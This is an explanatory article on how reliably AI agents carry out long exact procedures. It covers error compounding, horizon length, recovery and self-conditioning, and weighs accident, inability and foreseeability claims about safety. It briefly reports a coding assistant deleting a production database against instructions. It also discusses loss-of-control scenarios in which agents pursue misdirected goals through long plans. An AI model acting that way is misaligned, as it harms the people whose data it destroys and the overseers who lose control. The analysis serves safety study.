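# Reliability of AI Agents Over Long Exact Procedures, and What It Means for Safety

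## What it means for an agent to be reliable over a long exact procedure

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions one after another, with little or no human guidance between them. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, search the web and operate computer programs. Some of these tasks take hundreds or thousands of actions, and in some a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. How often agents succeed at such tasks, and what happens when they fail, affect how useful they are and how much harm they could do.

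### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text. The model takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model computes the probability of each possible choice, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same model on the same instructions can therefore differ, which is one reason an agent can fail at a job it has completed before.

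Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context, the text available to it at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results that the software has added. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory. It is finite, and a long job can outgrow it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual remedies. The model can summarise its work so far and start afresh from the summary, or it can keep notes in a file and read them back later. The guide warns that an overly aggressive summary drops details whose importance becomes clear only later, and that models recall details less accurately as the context fills up. A lost detail may not matter when the job is to write an essay, but when the job is to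 process a list in order, it may be the number of the last item finished.

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs tools, such as a web browser, a database connection or a program that runs code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, and that other software runs the operation and puts the result back into the context. For example, a tool call might request customer record 312, and the result would be the contents of that record or an error message.

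The agent is a loop built around these calls. The model reads the context and issues a call, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. An agent can check its progress against the results of tool calls, but the guide also warns that this autonomy brings a potential for compounding errors. A wrong entry at step 40 stays in the context, and later steps build on it.

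Most leading models are now thinking models, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists thinking as always on for that model, which was released in June 2026. An agent can use this reasoning between tool calls, for example to compare a record it has just copied with the original. The model generates the reasoning by the same process as the rest of its text, so the reasoning can also contain mistakes.

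### Exact procedures

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each customer, it reads the old entry, splits the name into two fields, reformats the date of birth and writes the result to the new database. Each of these steps is easy. But suppose the agent skips an address at record 18,207, and every address after that is assigned to the previous customer. More than half of the customers now have the wrong address. Or suppose it swaps the day and the month in a single date of birth, and eight months later that customer fails an age check for no reason anyone can find. This error does much less damage, but the migration is still wrong.

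An exact procedure here is a sequence of steps in which every step must be right, or be repaired, for the result to be right. An agent that notices the missing address at record 18,300 and goes back to correct the ninety-odd entries in between has still completed the procedure. Noticing an error and undoing it before it spoils the result is called recovery. Some steps, such as deleting the old database, don't allow recovery because they leave the agent with nothing to copy from.

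A draft report on the shop's sales, by contrast, can contain a clumsy paragraph and a misplaced section and still be useful, because an editor will fix both. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their research on agents, write that tools of this kind get a reliability "discount" because somebody reviews their output. Somebody could review the migration too, but checking 40,000 records by eye takes about as long as moving them by hand, so the same discount is hard to justify there.

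A single task often includes both exact work and work where small errors matter less. The sales report, for example, probably has a table of monthly totals that must be exactly right, even though the rest of the report allows more leeway. The number of records also doesn't determine the number of steps. An agent that can write programs may replace 40,000 rounds of copying with one script, and the result then depends almost entirely on whether the script is correct.

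### Planning and execution

The plan for the migration fits on half a page, but carrying it out takes much longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) builds on this difference. It defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. Its example is an agent that books flights. The plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. To execute the plan, the agent performs a series of small operations, looking up one fact after another and combining each with what it has so far, until it has made a booking. Both planning and execution depend on knowing how to do each kind of step.

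An agent that books the wrong flight may have had a bad plan, lacked some piece of knowledge, or slipped while following a good plan, and the ticket alone doesn't show which. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken slips in execution for poor reasoning. They suggest that execution got less attention because it looks mundane. A language model that can devise a routine will not necessarily follow it reliably, though it is natural to assume so because people who have learned a routine are usually dependable at it and tend to improve with practice.

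Two of their useful measures are step accuracy and horizon length. Step accuracy is the chance that an agent carries out a single step correctly, whatever happened before it. If an agent correctly adds 5 to a wrong running total, that step counts as correct even though the total is still wrong. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake at a stated success rate, such as 50%. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model, because small chances of error add up over many steps.

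### Capability, reliability and safety

An agent that has migrated the database correctly once is capable of the task. It is reliable if it does so every time, or close enough to every time for the shop's purposes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats capability and reliability as separate properties, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, the paper divides reliability into several parts. Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions turn out alike. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change a little, for instance when a database returns its columns in a different order. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it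 succeeds. The paper also includes safety, which it deliberately defines narrowly as how bad the consequences are when something goes wrong.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each get 99 records in 100 right. One fails only on names in non-Latin scripts, and fails on all of them. The other drops records at random. A shop can work with the first agent, since a clerk can enter those customers by hand. With the second, the clerk doesn't know which records are missing. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable, since an agent that fails the same task on every attempt is perfectly consistent.

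For agents that act on the world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list. It also recommends measuring the whole run, not only its end. That seems right especially for exact procedures, because two runs can end with identical databases even if one passed through a stage when a power cut would have destroyed everything.

Safety in the wider sense differs from reliability. The standard treatment is safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which begins its argument by rejecting the assumption that a more reliable system is a safer one. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Because reliability is defined by a specification and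 safety by losses, a system can have one without the other.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how a system can be reliable but unsafe. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers would have expected from legs of that kind. The software treated the signals as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed even though every component had met its requirements. Leveson also gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

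An unreliable system can also be safe. Engineers design fail-safe systems to end up in a harmless state when they break down, so these systems can break down often without hurting anyone. Human operators who depart from the written procedure are unreliable by definition, but they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

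The database migration can go wrong in the same two ways. An agent might copy all 40,000 records without an error, including the card numbers, into a table that every employee can read, because nobody told it not to. Another agent might stop at every entry it can't parse and leave the old database untouched, which would be a nuisance but do no harm.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, doesn't go as far as Leveson, and describes robustness as often necessary for safety, though not sufficient. The difference probably depends on whether stopping is harmless. An agent that can halt and leave things as they were can be safe without being reliable. But if the shop has already switched off the old system and customers are placing orders, a half-finished migration is itself an accident, so safety requires the agent to finish the job.

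Whether an agent is reliable also depends on whose requirements count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions is reliable by the user's half of that definition. An agent can also dependably pursue something that nobody asked for. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from statistics to divide a model's error into bias, which is the same each time, as when the model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance, which changes from run to run. Making an agent more consistent reduces variance but not bias, and an agent with a bad goal becomes more dangerous as its execution improves.

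### Three claims about safety

Long-run reliability bears on safety in three ways, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The accident claim is that unreliable agents cause harm by getting legitimate tasks wrong. An agent's mistake may change a database or spend money before anyone can intervene, whereas a person sees a chatbot's mistake before it has any effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as the reason agent failures can do more damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's production database against instructions. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so counting errors without weighing their severity gives little indication of the total harm.

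The inability claim, by contrast, is that an agent that can't keep a long sequence of steps on track may be unable to complete a harmful plan, whether the plan comes from a malicious user or from the agent's own misdirected goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this reasoning to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which no one can rein in AI systems. Such scenarios would probably require long, complex plans, and the report's assessment in February 2026 was that agents could not sustain them. Agents have improved since, so that assessment needs fresh evidence. It also assumes that the plans leave little room for mistakes or repeated attempts. Unreliability is a strong barrier if a harmful plan is an exact procedure and the agent gets one try, but a weak one if the plan tolerates slips, or if the agent can try again because failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

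The foreseeability claim concerns what people can know in advance. Rabanser and colleagues adopt the safety engineering principle that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Operators can put a guard, a backup or a human check where they expect trouble. They can't do that for a fault that might occur anywhere in 40,000 steps, and a successful trial run gives them limited reassurance if the next run may go differently. Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents for this reason. Unpredictability also makes it harder to rely on an agent's inability to complete a procedure, since nobody can be sure the agent will fail when people want it to.

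These claims can all be true of an agent that occasionally wrecks a database, can't complete any elaborate harmful plan, and goes wrong on runs that no one can identify in advance. But the claims depend on different facts, and progress affects them differently. Higher step accuracy should mean fewer accidents per task, though people may respond by handing over more tasks. It also weakens whatever protection comes from agents being unable to carry out harmful plans, and it may leave the remaining failures as hard to predict as before. A finding can therefore support one claim and undercut another, so the evidence has to be judged against each claim separately.

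## Theory: how small error rates add up over many steps

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. It gets two steps in a row right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps without an error, a 37% chance of finishing 100, and about one chance in 23,000 of finishing 1,000.

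The same equation gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps n at which the chance of success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, n is −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues give the same formula and call it illustrative, since it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

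When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 0.004% |
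| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 | 99% |

Raising step accuracy from 50% to 90% extends the 50% horizon only from 1 step to 7, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a test made of short questions can therefore show progress levelling off while the horizon grows exponentially. For the horizon to keep doubling from a single step, step accuracy has to rise by smaller and smaller amounts, from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, then to 92%. The doubling from 64 steps to 128 takes only half a percentage point. This matters for the inability claim because a barrier that depends on agents losing their way could disappear while scores on short tests barely change.

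A high success rate requires a much lower error rate per step than a 50% horizon suggests. To have a 99% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent can make only about one error per 100,000 steps on average. For the same chance of migrating the shop's 40,000 customer records correctly, counting each record as one step, the limit is about one error per 4 million. At one error per 10,000, which most people would call careful work, the whole migration would be correct less than 2% of the time.

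The formula also implies that an operator who knows p exactly still cannot predict where a given run will fail. At 99% step accuracy, about one run in ten fails within the first 10 steps, and one in ten is still going after 229. If the error rate is constant, past success does not change the chance of future errors, so an agent that has moved 39,000 records correctly runs the same risk over the last 1,000 as it did over the first.

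### LeCun's argument that language models must drift into error

The formula became well known as an argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta and New York University, put it forward in 2023. His argument concerns autoregressive models, which generate each token based on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gives each token some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign, and proposed systems that search for a sequence of actions meeting explicit objectives. He was still making the argument at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU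 seminar*.

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) grants in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it rests on three disputed assumptions: that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that they are never corrected. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, and the interviewer asked in reply whether a model might correct itself.

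The third assumption holds automatically if e is defined to count only errors that no later token could repair. But then nobody knows the value of e, and there's no particular reason for it to stay the same from one token to the next. The formula predicts collapse only if e stays well above zero as the text grows. One reason to expect this is that a mistake leaves the model with a context unlike the text it was trained on. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that text can be unlike the training data and still be true and coherent.

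The argument has not predicted the behavior of language models in general very well. An error rate of 1% per token would make most answers of more than 70 tokens wrong, yet models write coherent texts many pages long. The argument fits exact procedures better, because an essay can continue in many acceptable ways, while a customer's record has only one correct date of birth. An agent that copies records without checking them is therefore fairly close to what the formula describes.

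### Changing error rates and clustered errors

If the error rate can vary from step to step, a hazard rate replaces the single p. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the chance of surviving n steps as the product of (1 − hazard) over all n steps. This formula always holds, but it becomes p^n only when the hazard is the same at every step.

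Suppose an agent's risk of failure at each step rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 200 steps. It then finishes all 200 steps less than 2% of the time, compared with 13% if the risk stays at 1%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every 50 steps, the chance of success levels off at about 48%, however long the task gets. Sinha and colleagues found that their models' error rate rose as the task went on, whereas one would expect a person's to fall as they settled into a routine. Part of the increase came from self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones appear in the context.

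Dependence between errors can make an agent more or less likely to complete a long task than if errors were independent. An agent that misunderstands the task in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no other errors has a step accuracy of 99%. Its chance of completing a task of any length is also 99%. An agent that makes exactly one error in every hundred steps has the same step accuracy but never completes a hundred-step task correctly. If its errors were independent, it would do so 37% of the time.

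Real agents' errors tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed runs in which annotators had marked each step right or wrong. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in tasks on a computer terminal. After a wrong step, these rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering probably occurs because hard tasks produce many errors whatever the agent has done before.

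Clustering of this kind does harm when recovery is possible, because an agent in the middle of a run of mistakes is badly placed to repair them. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect it to make reliability fall faster with length, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. That doesn't follow for an exact procedure without recovery, where the first error spoils the result and later errors make no difference. If the software figures held at every step, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. Putting that average into the formula would give a 50% horizon of 14 steps, but the agent would actually have an even chance of getting through 22 steps without an error.

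### Recovery

If an agent with step accuracy p catches and undoes a share r of its errors, it leaves a lasting error on a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps. With 99% step accuracy and r = 0.9, that is one step in a thousand, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 690, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors. If the agent catches and undoes only half of its errors, the horizon doubles.

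Measured values of r can be far below 0.9. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover, first tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks that involve many rounds of tool calls. By a stronger model's judgment, the agent later recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps. In the simple recovery model, this rate lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 85, a factor of about 1.2.

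A model's rate of correcting its own errors, r, does not have to rise with its accuracy, p. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes a comparison of older models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. One likely reason is that the errors a better model still makes are the ones it has trouble detecting. After correction, the strongest model was still far ahead, with about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

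The formula overstates the benefit of recovery because it assumes that checking never introduces errors. Suppose the check that catches 90% of errors also turns one correct step in a thousand into an error. The surviving error rate is then about 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the 690 steps shrink to about 350. A check can even raise the error rate if correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones, as they do when a good agent follows an easy procedure.

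Recovery also takes time, and an error can become permanent before anyone notices it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by a repairable error, or irreversibly failed. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, a run of 100 steps ends clean about 5% of the time. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the contamination, the run ends clean about 60% of the time. A contaminated run is then five times as likely to recover as to fail permanently at each step, so the agent eventually repairs about five errors in six. Like better checking, backups and delays before deletion help by giving the agent more time to recover.

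Some errors can't be undone. An agent can reset a test database, as Wang and colleagues note, but it can't unsend a message. If a tenth of an agent's errors are irreversible, even perfect detection of the rest can't extend the horizon more than tenfold. With r = 0.9 for the reversible errors, the 69 steps become about 365, rather than the 690 they would become if every error were reversible. Recovery attempts can also cause irreversible errors. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated an outside effect, such as a payment, in 53% of trials.

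How often an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on its environment. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent solved the task despite a first mistake. Agents recovered in 72% of such runs in software repair, where failing tests and error messages exposed the mistake, but in only 19% on the computer terminal. The researchers also flagged 65 unsafe actions across 2,518 runs and judged 75% of those actions irreversible, though this share doesn't apply to errors in general. For the accident claim, whether an action can be undone matters more than the horizon does, because an agent can finish nearly every task and still delete something that nobody can restore.

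### Hard steps and total length

A rival view holds that total length is the wrong thing to count. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the tokens of a text into k key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. The chance of a correct text is then the product of two terms, one for each kind:

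(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

In the studies they draw on, key tokens make up roughly 5 to 10% of the total. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others are practically never wrong. The whole text would be correct 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

The paper's larger claim is that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n. If k grows with the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens and succeeds 37% of the time. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the success rate falls only as a power of n. If k stops growing once the main facts of the text are settled, extra length doesn't lower the success rate. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so these curves are possibilities rather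 than fits to data.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Architecture of Errors*, arguing that only some key decisions are hard, and that within a bounded line of work, such as reviewing one type of contract, the hard ones produce a limited number of recurring errors that engineers can fix with suitable tools. They also reexamine five studies often cited as evidence of steep decay, and argue that in each the decline follows something other than the number of tokens. In one, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They attribute the drop to the number of intermediate results, since multiplying four-digit numbers involves 16 partial products and multiplying three-digit numbers involves 9. In another, accuracy fell as the model had to combine more facts, but held up for single facts as the surrounding text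 grew to 4,000 tokens.

This reinterpretation is persuasive about tokens but much less reassuring about exact procedures, where the number of steps that can go wrong normally grows in proportion to the length of the job. The paper acknowledges this for multiplication, in which nearly every intermediate result is a hard decision. Accuracy on multiplication also fell faster than independent errors would predict. If 9 partial products are all correct 59% of the time, 16 should all be correct about 39% of the time, but GPT-4's accuracy was 4%.

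The shop's migration shows how far the hard-step view holds. Suppose 1% of the names are awkward to split and the agent gets 1% of those wrong, while on ordinary names it errs once in 100,000. The 400 awkward names alone bring the chance of a correct migration below 2%, so it makes sense to work on them first. But even if the agent gets every awkward name right, the 39,600 ordinary names still limit the chance of success to 67%, and doubling the number of customers would lower that to 45%. *The Architecture of Errors* notes in an appendix that errors on easy steps can be enough to miss a target for the whole sequence, and that the chance of success then decays exponentially with length again.

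The view also relies on easy tokens becoming easier as context grows. That is plausible for prose, where each page narrows what can sensibly come next, but in a list of customers, the first eighteen thousand entries don't help predict the next customer's date of birth. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with fixed right answers, in which no item is much harder than another, and found that accuracy dropped sharply at lengths of about 10 to 300 items. The drop was faster than independent errors would produce, so a small number of hard steps can't easily explain it.

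The hard-step view has better support when length is measured in human working time. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models tasks ranging from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so the same increase in human time evidently doesn't add the same difficulty in both fields. However, those scores include credit for partly finished work, which doesn't count in an exact procedure. The number of hard steps can also stop growing with length if the agent replaces the copying with a script.

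### What theory cannot supply

None of these formulas gives the values of p and r. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a much more elaborate theory, with rules for how long a chain of reasoning can safely run and when to stop it, but it also needs an error rate as an input. Its worked example is a 12-step query about regulations with a 3% error rate per step. Its central simplification is that the next step depends only on the current state, which the paper describes as a modelling assumption because a language model conditions on its whole context.

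A value of p measured on one task may not hold for another, even with the same model, because p depends on what counts as a step, how hard the steps are, and what has accumulated in the context. The value of r depends on whether the environment exposes errors and how long they stay reversible. Both values can change during a task, so a trial on the first 500 records doesn't establish how reliable the agent will be at record 30,000.

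Even if p did stay constant, it would be hard to measure precisely enough. An agent that completes 1,000 test steps without an error could still, at the 95% confidence level, have an error rate as high as 0.3%, which would give it a 50% horizon of 231 steps. To show that the agent meets the migration's requirement of at most one error in 4 million steps, the shop would have to run about 12 million test steps, or 300 complete migrations, without an error.

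## Experiments on procedures a model carries out alone

To measure slips in execution in isolation, researchers have built tasks that leave little room for bad plans, missing facts or faulty tools. The model gets the rules and all the necessary facts in its context and has to work through the procedure in its own text, without a calculator, a database or error messages.

### Keeping a running sum

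Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. They had supplied both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to execute the plan.

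The first tests used two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with thinking switched off so that each model had to answer straight away. All but the smallest model in each family got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would do equally well. Qwen3-32B started above that level, but its accuracy fell over successive turns.

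Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step correctly. Extra knowledge can't explain the difference, since the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task needed. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several internal circuits for the same operation, which together make fewer errors than one would alone.

They also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, however long they went on. When they were given the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number. So the difficulty seems to be carrying a value forward while doing something else.

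*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) extended this kind of breakdown to a 400-step ledger, using Qwen3-8B without thinking. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never lost count. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, but its error rate for duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of the later duplicates were harder to catch because they repeated a record from up to 300 steps earlier. The model also wrongly flagged new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times after it.

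A single figure for step accuracy would not show this difference. An agent moving the shop's customer records might copy the last thousand as accurately as the first thousand, but increasingly fail to notice customers who appear twice.

The model also lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. Giving the model a list of the codes it had already seen reduced its errors with duplicates, but also made it lose count in every run. Adding information to help with one part of a procedure can evidently make the model worse at another part.

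### Self-conditioning

The falling accuracy in the running-sum task could come from the growing length of the context, from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it, or from both. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context, and any further decline as they added errors had to come from the errors.

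Both effects appeared. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so making models larger had largely solved the problem of context length, at least up to that point. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is the self-conditioning effect.

Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment establishes only the effect, not the mechanism.

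Self-conditioning also can't explain why the share of Qwen3-32B's runs without any mistake fell below 50% so early, because a model can't condition on its own mistakes before it has made one. It does affect how much damage follows the first error. In the database migration, it could turn one wrong address into hundreds, which matters for the accident claim.

A model can also carry an old mistake forward without making any new ones. Around step 100, Serval edited one of the model's own answers to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept adding one to the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A measure of step accuracy would miss this error, since each addition was correct.

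Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs outside artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating their earlier mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These shares depend on the readers' judgment. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has found no better approach, and nobody altered the agents' histories to test which explanation was right.

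### Thinking and other remedies

Thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained with rewards for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh, and its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, so writing out intermediate steps is apparently not enough.

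Newer models may also be affected by earlier errors in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on problems with and without wrong earlier answers in the context. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between a model's accuracy with a clean context and its accuracy after two wrong answers was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Success on a problem with a clean context therefore imperfectly predicted success on the same problem after wrong answers. The correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

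Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error per 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one per 1,900.

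These results are for 2025 models, all of which have since been replaced. They are also rough, because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 runs for each leading model. If a model succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Still, the fivefold gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, released within a few months of each other, is a reason not to treat such a length as a stable limit. Anyone who relied on the inability claim in the summer of 2025 could have seen the margin shrink that much within months.

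In the single-turn test, a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel rather than step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are much harder to multiply in parallel. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices, and with it they could multiply many more.

Other remedies helped less. The researchers told models to check the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the same model, improved Gemma3-12B only marginally. Step-by-step reasoning helped it far more with the same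 number of tokens.

Removing old turns from the context worked better. Gemma3-12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. This works because a running sum needs only the last total and the next number, but an agent that has to recognise a customer from 300 records ago would lose the information it needs.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months before the running-sum results, another experiment started a public argument about whether failures on long procedures are failures of reasoning. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

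In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to thinking models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles and worse on larger ones, and beyond a certain size they almost never succeeded. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also started to produce shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that carry over to larger problems.

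*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, is the best-known reply. One of its objections is plainly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included unsolvable cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three. They have since dropped these cases, and they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But the length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, in up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences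 of moves work.

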